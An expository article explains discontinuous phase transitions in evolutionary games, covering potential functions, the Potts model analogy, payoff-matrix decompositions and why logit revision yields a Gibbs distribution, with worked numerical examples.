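# Discontinuous phase transitions in evolutionary games: potential functions, Potts models and statistical mechanics

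## What does it mean to call a jump in strategy frequency a phase transition?

Evolutionary game theory studies large populations whose members interact repeatedly, each following a strategy, and in which strategies with high payoffs gain followers. In many of its models, a slightly higher payoff gives a strategy slightly more followers. In some, a tiny change in a payoff, or in how carefully people choose, makes a strategy's share of the population jump. Physicists call sudden changes like this in matter, such as the freezing of water, phase transitions. Since the 1990s, physicists and game theorists have also used the term for populations, sometimes because the same mathematics provably describes both cases and sometimes because the two look alike.

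Suppose each member of a large population uses one of three equally good file formats. People care only about how many others can open their files, so each person's payoff is the share of the population that uses the same format. Occasionally someone reconsiders and tends to choose the format with the highest payoff at that moment, but the choice is partly random, and the noise level T measures how random. When T is high, each format has a third of the population. As T is slowly lowered, equal shares remain the most probable state until T ≈ 0.361, when the most probable state becomes one in which a single format has two thirds of the population and the other two have a sixth each. At no noise level is the leading format's most probable share between one third and two thirds. Costeniuc, Ellis and Touchette proved the theorem behind these figures in *Complete Analysis of Phase Transitions and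 Ensemble Equivalence for the Curie-Weiss-Potts Model*, for a model of magnetism rather than a game.

### Payoffs, shares and noisy choice

The entry A(k, l) of a payoff matrix A is the payoff to strategy k when it meets strategy l. For the file formats, the matrix has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a well-mixed population, where everyone interacts equally with everyone else, the payoff to strategy k is the average F_k = Σ_l A(k, l) x_l, where x_l is the strategy frequency of l, the share of the population that uses it. A state is a Nash equilibrium if nobody can do better by switching alone. Each state in which everybody uses the same format is a Nash equilibrium. In a very large population, the even three-way split is also one, because every format then has a payoff of 1/3.

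To say where a population goes, one needs a rule for how its members change. The best known is the replicator equation,

dx_k/dt = x_k (F_k − F̄),

where F̄ is the average payoff in the population. A strategy that pays more than the average grows, at a percentage rate equal to the excess. Sandholm (2007), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, derives the equation from imitation: a person looks at somebody chosen at random and, if that other person earns more, copies her with a probability proportional to the difference. A strategy that nobody uses therefore stays unused. The equation also has no noise in it. Give one file format a slight lead and it ends up with everybody, so a share of two thirds is only something the population passes through.

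Noise comes in with the logit rule. Under it, a revising player picks strategy k with probability

exp(F_k/T) / Σ_l exp(F_l/T).

At large T the choice is close to uniformly random, and as T goes to zero the player almost always takes the best strategy. In the file format example at T ≈ 0.361, with shares of two thirds, a sixth and a sixth, the leading format's payoff is one half higher than each rival's. The exponential turns that difference into odds of 4 to 1 to 1, which give the same shares again. The uneven state therefore reproduces itself, and the even split does too, at any level of noise. Working out which of the two states a population is likely to be in takes statistical mechanics, because the rule only describes one person's choice.

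### Energy, entropy and free energy

Statistical mechanics handles systems of very many parts by working out how probable each arrangement of the parts is. Its standard example is a magnet. Every atom carries a spin, a tiny magnet that in the Ising model points either up or down; the Potts model is the version in which each spin takes one of q states. The energy is lower when spins match. Heat keeps knocking them out of line, and the temperature T measures how strongly. The Gibbs distribution gives an arrangement s with energy E(s) the probability

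p(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z, with Z = Σ_s exp(−E(s)/T).

Z is the partition function. It makes the probabilities add up to one, and the derivatives of its logarithm give the average energy and many other quantities.

Some games have a potential, a function of all players' choices that changes by the same amount as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches. In such a game, the logit rule leads in the long run to exactly this distribution, with the potential in place of −E. Szabó and Fáth present the proof in *Evolutionary games on graphs* and credit it to the economist Lawrence Blume, whose work on the subject begins with *The Statistical Mechanics of Strategic Interaction* (1993). For the file formats, the potential is the number of matching pairs of people divided by the population size N.

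In a group of thirty people, 210 pairs match when twenty people use one format and five use each of the others, compared with 135 when ten use each format. At T ≈ 0.361, this makes any particular lopsided arrangement about a thousand times as probable as any particular even one. But there are about 5.6 trillion ways to divide thirty people into ten, ten and ten, and only 7.6 billion ways to put twenty on a given format and five on each of the others. That is about 730 times fewer, so the two effects nearly cancel.

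Entropy is the logarithm of such a count. Per player, in a large population, it comes to S(x) = −Σ_k x_k ln x_k, which is zero when everybody agrees and reaches its maximum, ln 3 ≈ 1.10, at the even split. Write v(x) for the potential per player. Multiplying the number of arrangements by the probability of each gives shares x a probability proportional to exp(−N f(x)/T), where

f(x) = −v(x) − T S(x)

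is the free energy per player. Its lowest point is the most probable state. High noise gives the entropy term more weight and so produces disorder; low noise leaves the potential in charge, and the population agrees. Because N stands in the exponent, small differences become decisive in large populations: with a thousand people at T ≈ 0.361, a difference of 0.01 in f makes one state about a trillion times as probable as another. (Some authors flip the sign. Szabó and Borsos (2015), in *Evolutionary potential games on lattices*, work with potential plus noise times entropy and look for its highest point.)

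### Jumping and splitting

For the three formats, f can be plotted as a curve against the share of the leading format, with the other two splitting the rest equally. At high noise the curve has one valley, at a share of one third. As noise falls, a second, shallower valley forms away from the first. The two are equally deep at T ≈ 0.361, and below that the second is deeper. The lowest point therefore jumps from the first valley to the second without passing through the shares in between. This is a discontinuous, or first-order, transition. The quantity that jumps, here the share of the leading format, is the order parameter, and the quantity being varied, here T, is the control parameter.

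With two formats, by contrast, the shares do not jump. The curve again has a single valley, at one half, when noise is high. As T falls, the bottom of that valley flattens, and at T = 1/2, the critical value that follows from the formula in *Limit Theorems and Coexistence Probabilities for the Curie-Weiss Potts Model* (2008), it splits into two valleys that quickly move apart. By the approximation that Szabó and Borsos give for noise just below the critical value, the division is about 59 to 41 when noise is one per cent below it and 53 to 47 when noise is a tenth of a per cent below. The division gets arbitrarily close to even as noise approaches the critical value. The shares therefore have only a kink there, and physicists call this a continuous transition.

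*New Understanding of the Bethe Approximation and the Replica Method* (2013) defines the order of a phase transition using the logarithm of Z per unit, as a function of β = 1/T, in the limit of an infinitely large system. The transition is first-order if the function's first derivative jumps, and second-order if the first derivative is continuous but the second jumps. The first derivative is the average potential per player, which jumps from 1/6 to 1/4 for the three formats.

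That definition requires infinite size because a finite system has no phase transitions, as Kadanoff (2009) states in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. For finitely many spins, Z is a finite sum of exponentials that each vary smoothly with temperature. The sum is therefore smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too. Physicists took a while to accept this. In an account that Kadanoff quotes, the audience at a 1937 meeting in memory of van der Waals could not agree on whether the partition function could explain a sharp transition, and the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote.

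Strictly, then, a discontinuous transition is a property of a series of larger and larger populations. The switch from one state to the other gets steeper as the population size N grows, and it becomes a jump in the limit. In a population of thirty, the change is gradual. The free energy also does not describe timing. A large population can stay in the shallower minimum for a very long time, so an observer who lowers the noise step by step may see the jump later than the theory of the most probable state predicts.

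### The dictionary and its conditions

The correspondence that the file formats illustrate is easy to write down, and each line of it depends on something.

| In the game | In the physics | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| player | spin | each player holds one strategy at a time, and players revise one by one |
| strategy | spin state | the list of strategies is finite; in the plain Potts model they are also equally good |
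| potential | negative energy | the game has a potential |
| noise T | temperature | players use the logit rule, or another rule with the same long-run distribution |
| strategy frequency | order parameter | the population is large, and the frequency differs between the two phases |

The line about the potential is the most likely to fail. A physical system has a single energy function, whereas a game has a payoff function for each player, and Szabó and Fáth call games that reduce to one function an exception rather than a rule. Galam and Walliser (2009), in *Ising model versus normal form game*, attribute the difficulty to the couplings. Physicists assume that spin i influences spin j as much as j influences i, as action and reaction require, but people need not influence each other equally. Similarly, Blume and Durlauf, in *Equilibrium Concepts for Social Interaction Models*, report that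 in models with two choices, what they call a Gibbs equilibrium typically does not exist, and where it does, the agents have to be much alike.

Even where a potential exists, a high potential does not mean that players are well off, and a population at its minimum free energy may be stuck in a poor outcome. In Sandholm's example of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 1 each, but a player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does. The potential is therefore highest where both defect. Galam and Walliser found that a model of two Ising spins can reproduce every pattern of Nash equilibria in games with two players and two actions, but that it fails once one also considers whether another outcome would be better for both players.

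Noise can mean several things in a game. Szabó and Borsos list fluctuating payoffs, mistaken decisions, and the risk a player accepts in the hope of doing better later. *Asymmetric games on networks* (2024) equates the inverse temperature with the players' rationality. These interpretations give the same formula but would require quite different measurements.

The last line of the table also needs careful interpretation. The jump occurs in the share of whichever format leads. Because the three file formats are interchangeable, the share of any particular format, averaged over the whole Gibbs distribution, is exactly one third at every noise level and does not jump.

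### Three sources of a jump

In the opening case, the payoff function stays fixed while the noise T changes. The jump comes from feedback, because each person who joins the leading format raises its payoff for the next person. Each individual's logit choice probabilities still vary smoothly with T and with the shares.

The same kind of feedback can produce a jump when the noise stays fixed and a payoff changes. Suppose there are two formats at T = 0.4, below the critical value, and users of the first receive a small bonus regardless of what others use. As the bonus rises from just below zero to just above it, the most probable share of the first format jumps from about one in seven to about six in seven. In a magnet, an external magnetic field plays the role of the bonus, and Kadanoff describes the corresponding jump, in which the magnetisation keeps its size but reverses direction. The two-format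 model thus has a continuous transition when the noise varies and a discontinuous one when the bonus varies, as *Information Theory and Statistical Physics* (2010) sets out for the equivalent spin model. Calling a game's transition continuous or discontinuous therefore means little unless the control parameter is named.

A jump can also occur simply because the payoffs themselves contain a step. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, study the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or leaves both with nothing. Offers and demands are either low (l) or high (h). Prejudiced players favor their own kind by raising a low offer to l + e and lowering a high demand to h − e. When e is below (h − l)/2, the raised offer is still less than the lowered demand, so the responder refuses. When e reaches that value, the offer meets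 the demand and the responder accepts. With l = 0.1 and h = 0.5, the threshold is e = 0.2. There, the payoff to a prejudiced player with a high offer and a high demand, against a prejudiced player who is spiteful (low offer, high demand), jumps from 0.5 to 0.8. The share of spiteful players rises sharply at the same point. Patra and colleagues call this a discontinuous phase transition and liken the population to an eight-state Potts model at constant temperature.

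Kadanoff's argument that finite systems cannot have phase transitions assumes that energies vary smoothly with the control parameter. It does not apply where payoffs jump, and there the long-run strategy frequencies can jump too, in a population of any size.

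## When does a game have a potential function?

The file formats have a potential, but most games have none. The general definition comes from a 1996 paper by the game theorists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley. Write s_i for the choice of player i and s_−i for the choices of everybody else. A game with payoffs u_i has an exact potential V if

V(s_i′, s_−i) − V(s_i, s_−i) = u_i(s_i′, s_−i) − u_i(s_i, s_−i)

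for every player i, every two strategies s_i and s_i′ of that player, and every combination of choices by the others. The same function has to work for all players at once. If there is one, it is unique except for an added constant, because a chain of single switches connects any two configurations. A configuration in which no single switch raises V is a Nash equilibrium. A finite game with a potential therefore always has at least one equilibrium in which nobody randomises, at the point where V is highest.

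The best-known games with an exact potential are congestion games, which Robert Rosenthal described in 1973, before exact potentials were defined. In one example, drivers choose roads, and the travel time t_r(n) on road r depends only on the number n of drivers who use it. Consider the sum t_r(1) + t_r(2) + … up to the actual number of drivers on each road, added over all roads. When a driver moves from road a to road b, this total loses her old travel time on a and gains her new one on b, so minus the total is an exact potential. File formats work the same way, except that they get better with use. Each user of a format with n users receives a payoff of (n − 1)/N, and adding up 0, 1, …, n − 1 and dividing by N gives n(n − 1)/2N, the number of matching pairs divided by N. Monderer and Shapley proved that every finite game with an exact potential is equivalent to some congestion game.

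An ordinal potential meets a weaker condition. It must rise whenever a player gains by switching, but the rise can be of any size. Suppose two people each choose between two formats, and a match is worth 3 to one of them and 1 to the other. A function that is 1 when they match and 0 when they do not is an ordinal potential. An ordinal potential is enough to show that people who switch only when they gain eventually stop, but it is too weak for statistical mechanics because the probability of a switch under the logit rule depends on the size of the gain.

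### A test with four steps

We can test whether a game has an exact potential without constructing one. Starting from any configuration, player i switches strategy, then player j switches, then i switches back, and finally j switches back. For each switch, we record the payoff change of the player who switches. If the game has a potential V, these four numbers are the changes in V around a closed loop, so they sum to zero. Monderer and Shapley proved the converse, that a game has an exact potential if the sum is zero around every such loop.

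To see why, we fix a reference configuration and reach any other configuration by having players switch, one at a time, from their reference strategies to their new ones. V at the new configuration is the sum of the payoff gains each player gets from her own switch. The order of the switches doesn't matter, because swapping two consecutive switches replaces one half of a four-step loop with the other half. The loop sums to zero, so both halves give the same total, and repeated swaps produce every possible order. If two configurations differ only in player i's strategy, we can let i switch last on the way to each. The two sequences are then identical up to the last step, so the difference in V is exactly the difference in player i's payoff.

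With two of its four terms moved to the other side, the test requires that j's switch change i's gain from switching by as much as i's switch changes j's. This is the precise form of the symmetry that physicists assume between spins. In the example with the unequal formats, these two changes are 6 and 2, so there is no exact potential. When choices are continuous, the test becomes a condition on second derivatives. Yildiz (2024) reports in *Potential Games* that, for firms that compete by setting prices, a potential exists only if demand is linear and symmetric.

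### What the test requires of a payoff matrix

When two players in a well-mixed population change strategies one at a time and then return to their original strategies, the changes in their payoffs against third parties cancel, because each player switches and switches back against the same opponents. Only the changes in their payoffs against each other remain, so testing the payoff matrix A is enough to determine whether the game has a potential function.

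Write A_ij for A(i, j). Let one player switch from i to j and back, and let the other switch from k to l and back. Apart from the factor 1/N, the four gains are

A_jk − A_ik, A_lj − A_kj, A_il − A_jl and A_ki − A_li.

It helps to define D_ij = A_ij − A_ji, the amount by which i earns more against j than j earns against i. The sum of the gains is then

D_ki + D_il + D_lj + D_jk.

If both players move between the same two strategies, the terms cancel in pairs, because D_ij = −D_ji and D_ii = 0. Every symmetric game with two strategies therefore has a potential, whatever its payoffs. If the players have one strategy in common, say l = i, what remains is D_ij + D_jk + D_ki = 0, or

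A_ij + A_jk + A_ki = A_ik + A_kj + A_ji.

If all four strategies differ, adding D_lk and D_kl, which cancel, splits the sum into two such triples. A symmetric matrix game therefore has a potential exactly when this triple condition holds for every three strategies.

The conditions on triples that include strategy 1 imply the conditions on all other triples, so a game with n strategies has (n − 1)(n − 2)/2 independent conditions. Szabó and Borsos obtain the same number by counting loops in a graph. There are no conditions for two strategies, one for three, and 21 for the eight strategies of the ultimatum game with prejudiced players. Each condition is an exact equation between payoffs, so a matrix with three or more strategies and arbitrary payoffs will almost certainly violate at least one.

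When the conditions hold, the matrix V_ij = A_ij − A_1j + A_j1 is symmetric, and the differences between entries in each column are the same as in A. The potential of the whole population is the sum of V(s_i, s_j) over all pairs of players, divided by N. In a large population, the potential per player is v(x) = ½ Σ_kl V_kl x_k x_l, which enters the free energy.

### The prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors

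In one prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. We can set the potential of mutual cooperation to 0. If one player defects, her payoff rises from 3 to 5, so the potential rises to 2. If the other player then defects too, his payoff rises from 0 to 1, so the potential rises to 3. Their total payoff is 6 when both cooperate, 5 when one does and 2 when neither does, so in this game the potential ranks the outcomes in the opposite order to total welfare.

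The same is true in a large population. If a share y of players defects, the potential per player is 2y − y²/2, which rises from 0 to 1.5 as y goes from 0 to 1. The average payoff is 3 − y − y², which falls from 3 to 1. Using minus the total payoff as the energy would therefore predict that careful players cooperate, but the logit rule makes nearly all of them defect. The mistake would go unnoticed in the file format example. There, both members of a pair always get the same payoff, so the total payoff is twice the potential.

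The two quantities can also be highest for different outcomes when cooperation is an equilibrium. In a stag hunt, each player does best by doing what the other does, and joint cooperation pays more than joint defection. Szabó and Borsos set these two payoffs to 1 and 0, and write T for a lone defector's payoff and S for a lone cooperator's. Mutual cooperation then has the higher potential only if S is greater than T − 1. With T = 0.8 and S = −0.5, its potential is −0.3, compared with 0 for mutual defection. This is because the potential depends not on the level of the payoffs but on what a player loses by switching alone, which is 0.2 from mutual cooperation and 0.5 from mutual defection.

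In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the triple condition fails because the payoffs of rock against paper, paper against scissors and scissors against rock sum to −3, while the three reversed payoffs sum to 3. Suppose Ann plays rock and Bob plays scissors. Bob switches to paper and gains 2, then Ann switches to scissors and also gains 2. Bob switches to scissors, turning his loss into a tie, and gains 1. Ann returns to rock and gains 1. Both players are now back at their original strategies, and the four switches have gained them 6 in total. An ordinal potential would have to rise with each of these gains and still return to its initial value, which is impossible, so rock-paper-scissors has no ordinal potential either.

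### Taking a payoff matrix apart

Many games are partly like the file formats and partly like rock-paper-scissors. *Flows and Decompositions of Games* (Candogan, Menache and colleagues, 2010) treats a game as a flow on a graph. Each configuration is a point, and the flow along a line between two points equals the switching player's gain. The flow splits uniquely into a part that runs uphill on some potential and a part that only circulates, with as much entering each point as leaving it, and in rock-paper-scissors the uphill part is zero.

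For a symmetric matrix game, the split requires little more than taking averages. In the notation of Király (2019), in *Phase Transitions in Evolutionary Potential Games*,

A_ij = μ + ε_i + γ_j + C_ij + R_ij,

where μ is the average of all entries, ε_i is the amount by which the average of row i exceeds μ, and γ_j is the same for column j. Whatever remains splits into a symmetric matrix C and an antisymmetric matrix R. The ε_i are the self-dependent part, a bonus that a player gets for her own strategy regardless of the opponent. The γ_j are the cross-dependent part, which only the opponent's strategy determines. C is the coordination part and R is the cyclic part.

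*Strategic Decompositions of Normal Form Games* (Hwang and Rey-Bellet, 2016) gives an example whose payoff matrix has the rows (4, −1, 1), (1, 2, −2) and (−1, 0, 2). The overall average is 2/3. The rows average 4/3, 1/3 and 1/3, so strategy 1 earns an average of 1 more than the other two. The columns have the same averages, so a player also earns an average of 1 more against an opponent who plays strategy 1. Subtracting the overall average and each row's and column's deviation from it leaves (2, −2, 0), (0, 2, −2) and (−2, 0, 2). The symmetric part of this remainder has 2 on the diagonal and −1 everywhere else, which is the file format game with its payoffs tripled and then lowered by 1. The antisymmetric part is rock-paper-scissors: strategy 2 beats 1, 3 beats 2 and 1 beats 3. The game therefore combines a Potts model, a bonus for one state, and a cycle that has no counterpart in the energy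 of a magnet.

A game has a potential exactly when its cyclic part, R, is zero. The cross-dependent part gives players no reason to switch strategies, so its potential is constant. The potential of the self-dependent part is the sum of the players' bonuses, and the coordination part is its own potential because both players get the same payoff from it. These potentials add up to V_ij = ε_i + ε_j + C_ij. If the whole game had a potential, subtracting V would leave a potential for R alone, and R would have to satisfy R_ij + R_jk + R_ki = 0 for every triple of strategies. Every row and column of R sums to zero, so summing this equation over all k gives nR_ij = 0, which means the game has no cyclic part.

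The literature uses several names for the same four parts:

| Part | Contribution to the potential | Candogan and colleagues | Hwang and Rey-Bellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| cross-dependent | none | nonstrategic | nonstrategic |
| self-dependent | the players' bonuses, added up | potential | zero-sum equivalent potential |
| coordination | the payoff itself | potential | normalized common interest |
| cyclic | no potential exists | harmonic | normalized zero-sum |

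The decomposition also explains why the potential of the prisoner's dilemma does not reflect welfare. With payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1.5 on average, while her partner's cooperation raises it by 3.5. The larger effect is cross-dependent, so it drops out of the potential. Candogan and colleagues show that changing only the nonstrategic part can make a game's Nash equilibria coincide with its Pareto optimal outcomes, those in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse.

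A game can have a potential even when the players' interests conflict. Suppose paper beats rock by 1, scissors beats paper by 1, and scissors beats rock by 2. One player's gain is always the other's loss, yet both sides of the triple condition equal zero. Scissors is the best strategy against everything, and the game consists of bonuses. In the usual cycle with unequal stakes, the stake in the cyclic part is the average of the three. For example, if paper beats rock by 1, rock beats scissors by 2, and scissors beats paper by 3, the game is ordinary rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 2, plus bonuses of 1/3 for rock and scissors and a penalty of 2/3 for paper.

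The cyclic part can make up a larger share of a game with more strategies. By Király's count, it contains one of the nine independent numbers for three strategies and 36 of the 100 for ten, and the proportion approaches one half as strategies are added. Models with many strategies and no special symmetry are therefore unlikely to have an exact potential.

A game with a small cyclic part can still resemble its nearest potential game. Candogan and colleagues prove that if no payoff differs by more than δ between two games, then at a Nash equilibrium of one, no player could gain more than 2δ by switching strategies in the other. In the example with nine payoffs, the two games are more alike than this bound guarantees, because each of the three states in which everyone plays the same strategy remains a Nash equilibrium when the cyclic part is put back. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game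 Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the same decomposition to score how close a game is to having a potential, with purely cyclic games scoring zero. The bound on equilibria does not show that the long-run distribution under noise stays close to a Gibbs distribution, and a cyclic part can cause lasting rotation among strategies.

In games with two different roles, a cycle needs only two strategies. Its basic form is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match and the other wants to differ. The pair who valued a match at 3 and 1 are playing a coordination game worth 2 to each, plus matching pennies worth 1, which adds 1 to the first player's value and subtracts 1 from the second's. Szabó and Borsos note that such a game still has an ordinal potential as long as the matching-pennies part is too weak to reverse either player's preference. In this game the matching-pennies part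 would have to be worth less than 2, and it is worth 1, so the game has an ordinal potential.

### Groups of more than two

So far, payoffs have come from interactions between two players. In a public goods game, n players each decide whether to pay a cost c into a common pot, which is multiplied by a factor r smaller than n and shared equally. This game is a sum of games between pairs, so the results above cover it. If the pot pays out only when enough players contribute, the game is no longer such a sum, and until recently it was unclear whether games of that kind have a potential.

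Szabó and Király (2025), in *Derivation of potential for group interactions in evolutionary games*, proved that they do, provided that there are only two strategies and that players with the same strategy get the same payoff. Let i be the number of players who use strategy B, and let a_i and b_i be the payoffs to users of A and B in that case. The potential depends only on i:

v(i) = (a_i + a_{i+1} + … + a_{n−1}) + (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_i).

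When one more player switches from A to B, v changes by b_{i+1} − a_i, which equals the change in that player's payoff. The loop test holds because this change is the same whichever player switches, and any closed path goes from i to i + 1 as often as it goes back, so the changes cancel.

In the ordinary public goods game, each extra contribution changes the potential by −c(1 − r/n). With five players, r = 3 and c = 1, each contribution lowers the potential by 0.4 but raises the group's total payoff by 2, as in the prisoner's dilemma. In a threshold version of the game, contributing costs 1, and all five players receive a benefit b if at least three of them contribute. The potential for zero to five contributors is then 0, −1, −2, b − 3, b − 4 and b − 5. When b is above 1, the potential has two peaks, at zero and at three contributors. As b rises past 3, the peak at three becomes the higher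 one, so the configuration that careful players favour changes abruptly although b changes smoothly.

The proof holds for groups of any size, including the entire population. A well-mixed population with two strategies therefore always has a potential, even when payoffs are not proportional to the strategies' shares. The restriction to two strategies is necessary, because rock-paper-scissors has no potential even though its players also get the same payoff when they use the same strategy.

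A potential does not guarantee a phase transition either. Szabó and Király simulated players on a square lattice, each of whom belongs to five groups: her own, made up of herself and her four nearest neighbours, and the four groups centred on those neighbours. Every member of a group gets 1 if two or three of its five members use B, and nothing otherwise. They chose these payoffs to produce stripes, but many other arrangements were just as good. At a noise of 0.1, the players formed a labyrinth-like pattern and earned an average of 4.9999 out of a possible 5, summed over the five groups, compared with 3.125 for random choices. In the Ising model, one ordered arrangement takes over the whole system when noise is low enough, but here none did, and both strategies stayed equally common at every noise level. Szabó and Király think the likely reason is that the best local patterns are so numerous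 and fit together so easily that none has to displace the others. The evidence is weakest below a noise of 0.1, where order would be most expected, because the simulations there took more than a million rounds to settle.

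## Why does noisy choice lead to a Gibbs distribution?

Blume's 1993 theorem applies to games with an exact potential V in which players revise their strategies one at a time by the logit rule. In the long run, the population spends a fraction exp(V(s)/T)/Z of its time in each configuration s, wherever it began. The proof compares each switch with its reverse.

### The proof

Each player revises their strategy at random moments, on average once per unit of time and independently of the other players. No two players ever revise at exactly the same moment.

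Take two configurations s and s′ that differ only in the strategy of player i. If her clock rings in s, she moves to s′ with probability exp(u_i(s′)/T)/D, where D is the sum of exp(payoff/T) over all her strategies. If it rings in s′, she moves back with probability exp(u_i(s)/T)/D. D is the same in both cases, because it depends only on what the others are doing, and they have not moved. Dividing one probability by the other gives

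rate(s → s′) / rate(s′ → s) = exp([u_i(s′) − u_i(s)]/T) = exp([V(s′) − V(s)]/T).

The second equality is the definition of an exact potential, and the proof uses the potential nowhere else. Under the Gibbs distribution, p(s′)/p(s) is also exp([V(s′) − V(s)]/T). Therefore

p(s) × rate(s → s′) = p(s′) × rate(s′ → s).

This condition, called detailed balance, means that every switch happens as often as its reverse. Each configuration then gains as much probability as it loses, so the distribution doesn't change. It is the only distribution with this property, and the population approaches it from any starting point, because every strategy always has a positive probability of being chosen and any configuration can turn into any other in at most N switches.

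Each player looks only at her own payoffs and does not need to know V. The potential matters because it gives every player's payoff differences in a single function. Physicists have used the same mechanism since the 1950s, when a group at Los Alamos sampled from the Gibbs distribution by making random changes to one part of a system at a time. Roy Glauber later used a similar rule to describe how the Ising model changes over time. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) notes that logit revision in a potential game and Glauber's dynamics are the same random process.

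If a population satisfies detailed balance, a recording of its long-run behaviour has the same statistics when played backwards, as Blume and Durlauf point out. Rock-paper-scissors does not have this property. The four switches by Ann and Bob gained them 6 in total, so under the logit rule that round trip is exp(6/T) times as probable as its reverse. Such a game still has a long-run distribution, but the population keeps circulating among the states in a preferred direction.

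### Three players

Let three people choose between formats A and B, with a payoff of 1/3 for each other person who makes the same choice. The potential is 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when one differs. At T = 1/3, V/T is therefore 3 or 1. Two configurations are unanimous and six are split, so

Z = 2e³ + 6e ≈ 56.5.

Each unanimous configuration has probability e³/Z ≈ 0.356, and each split one has probability e/Z ≈ 0.048. All three people agree about 71 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent if they chose at random.

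When everybody uses A, a person who reconsiders compares a payoff of 2/3 for staying with 0 for leaving. The odds are e² to 1 in favour of staying, so she leaves with probability 0.119. If she has left, her next revision takes her back with probability 0.881. Multiplying each of these probabilities by that of the starting configuration gives 0.356 × 0.119 and 0.048 × 0.881, both about 0.042, so the two moves balance. In the split configuration, each of the other two people matches exactly one person with either choice, so they choose at random, which is consistent with V being the same for all split configurations.

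Game theorists have mostly used Blume's theorem in the limit of vanishing noise, where all the probability falls on the configurations with the highest potential. *Learning to Coordinate over Networks with Bounded Rationality* (2026) keeps the noise fixed, so the probability of the best configuration stays clearly below one. Analyzing phase transitions that occur as noise varies requires this more general use of the theorem.

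### What the partition function gives

Differentiating ln Z with respect to β = 1/T multiplies each term of the sum by V and divides by Z, which gives the mean potential, 0.81 for the three players. Differentiating again gives the variance of the potential, here 0.091. The variance therefore determines how fast the mean potential changes with noise. The slope of the mean potential with respect to T is −0.091/T², or about −0.82, so raising T by 0.01 lowers the mean potential by about 0.008.

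The same method predicts the response to a payoff change. Suppose that users of A receive a bonus h regardless of what others do. This adds hn to the potential, where n is the number of A users, and the average of n then rises with h at the rate

d⟨n⟩/dh = Var(n)/T.

Without a bonus, n has a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.67, so the rate is about 5. A bonus of 0.01 raises the average number of A users from 1.5 to 1.55. If the three chose independently, the variance would be 0.75 and the effect less than half as large. Physicists call this link between spontaneous fluctuations and responses the fluctuation-dissipation theorem, and Szabó and Borsos describe it as a direct consequence of the Gibbs distribution. In a population that meets the conditions, one could estimate the effect of a small subsidy before paying it by observing how much the number of users varies.

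### Why a sharp jump needs a limit

The response stays smooth in a finite population, however steep it is. Under the logit rule with T above zero, every switching probability varies smoothly with the payoffs and the noise. The long-run distribution is the only solution of a finite set of linear equations whose coefficients are those probabilities, so it varies smoothly too. This argument covers any finite population in which every configuration can be reached and the switching probabilities are smooth, even one without a potential, whereas Kadanoff's argument about Z applies only where there is a Gibbs distribution.

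To see how a jump can appear in the limit, return to the two formats at T = 0.4 with a bonus h for the first. Nearly all the probability in a large population lies near two states, in which the first format has about six sevenths or one seventh of the users. Leaving aside factors that do not matter in the limit, these states contribute exp(Na) and exp(Nb) to Z, where a and b are smooth functions of h. The logarithm of Z per player is then

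(1/N) ln(e^{Na} + e^{Nb}).

This is smooth for every N, but as N grows it approaches the larger of a and b, which has a kink where the two cross, at h = 0. The slope of the logarithm, multiplied by T, is the average share of the first format, so in the limit that share jumps from one seventh to six sevenths at the kink.

The formula also shows how fast the change sharpens as the population grows. With a thousand players, a bonus of about 0.0012 makes the state in which the first format leads nine times as probable as the state in which it trails, and with a million players a bonus of 0.0000012 has the same effect. Kadanoff concludes that a phase transition is an extrapolation from the behaviour of large bodies. For a population of a million, the extrapolation is an excellent approximation to the long-run distribution.

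Kadanoff mentions infinitely strong interactions as another source of infinity besides a large population. Because the logit rule contains only payoffs divided by T, letting T go to zero has the same effect as making the payoffs infinitely large. Even three players can then jump, with all the long-run probability moving from unanimous B to unanimous A when the bonus for A changes from negative to positive, however small it is. The abrupt change in the threshold public goods game, where careful players switch from zero to three contributors as the benefit passes 3, also needs vanishing noise. The jump in the file formats example instead occurs at a definite positive noise level and needs a large population.

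At zero noise, however, the proof fails because some configurations can no longer be reached. A population in which everyone plays A, or everyone plays B, stays that way, and the outcome depends on the starting configuration and on who revises first. Blume (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of Best-Response Strategy Revision*, studies noise-free revision among neighbours and finds many configurations in which the population can get stuck. Pure imitation has the same problem because it never revives an unused strategy.

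### Revising together

The alarm clocks ensure that nobody else moves while a player is choosing. If everybody revises at once, each player responds to the others' old choices. Two people who want to match and always revise simultaneously will match exactly half the time, at any positive noise level. When they differ at low noise, each usually switches to the other's format, so they differ again. If they revised one at a time, they would nearly always match at low noise. In the three-player game at T = 1/3, simultaneous revision lowers the share of time in which all agree from 71 to 44 per cent.

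Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues proved in *Logit Dynamics with Concurrent Updates for Local Interaction Games* that simultaneous logit revision satisfies detailed balance if and only if the game is a sum of two-player games that each have an exact potential. In a threshold public goods game, logit revision therefore satisfies detailed balance when players revise one at a time, but generally not when they all revise together. Even when simultaneous revision satisfies detailed balance, its long-run distribution differs from that of one-at-a-time revision, as the drop to 44 per cent shows.

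Auletta and colleagues prove that the average difference between the numbers of users of two strategies is the same under both schemes if the network is bipartite, meaning that the players fall into two groups and interact only across them. A square lattice coloured like a chessboard is bipartite, and so is the pair of people above. Each format has one user on average under either scheme, but the pair's chance of matching is very different. A correct average share is therefore weak evidence that a population follows the Gibbs distribution.

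### Other kinds of error

The proof uses only the ratio of the two switching rates, so it also works for rules other than the logit rule. Szabó and Borsos list two from physics. In the Metropolis rule, a player considers one alternative at random, always accepts it if its payoff is at least as high, and accepts a loss of Δ with probability exp(−Δ/T). In Glauber's rule, she accepts a payoff change of Δu with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δu/T)). When the payoffs are equal, she always switches under the first rule and switches half the time under the second, but both rules lead to the same Gibbs distribution. The result also holds if some players revise more often than others, because this multiplies the rates in both directions by the same factor.

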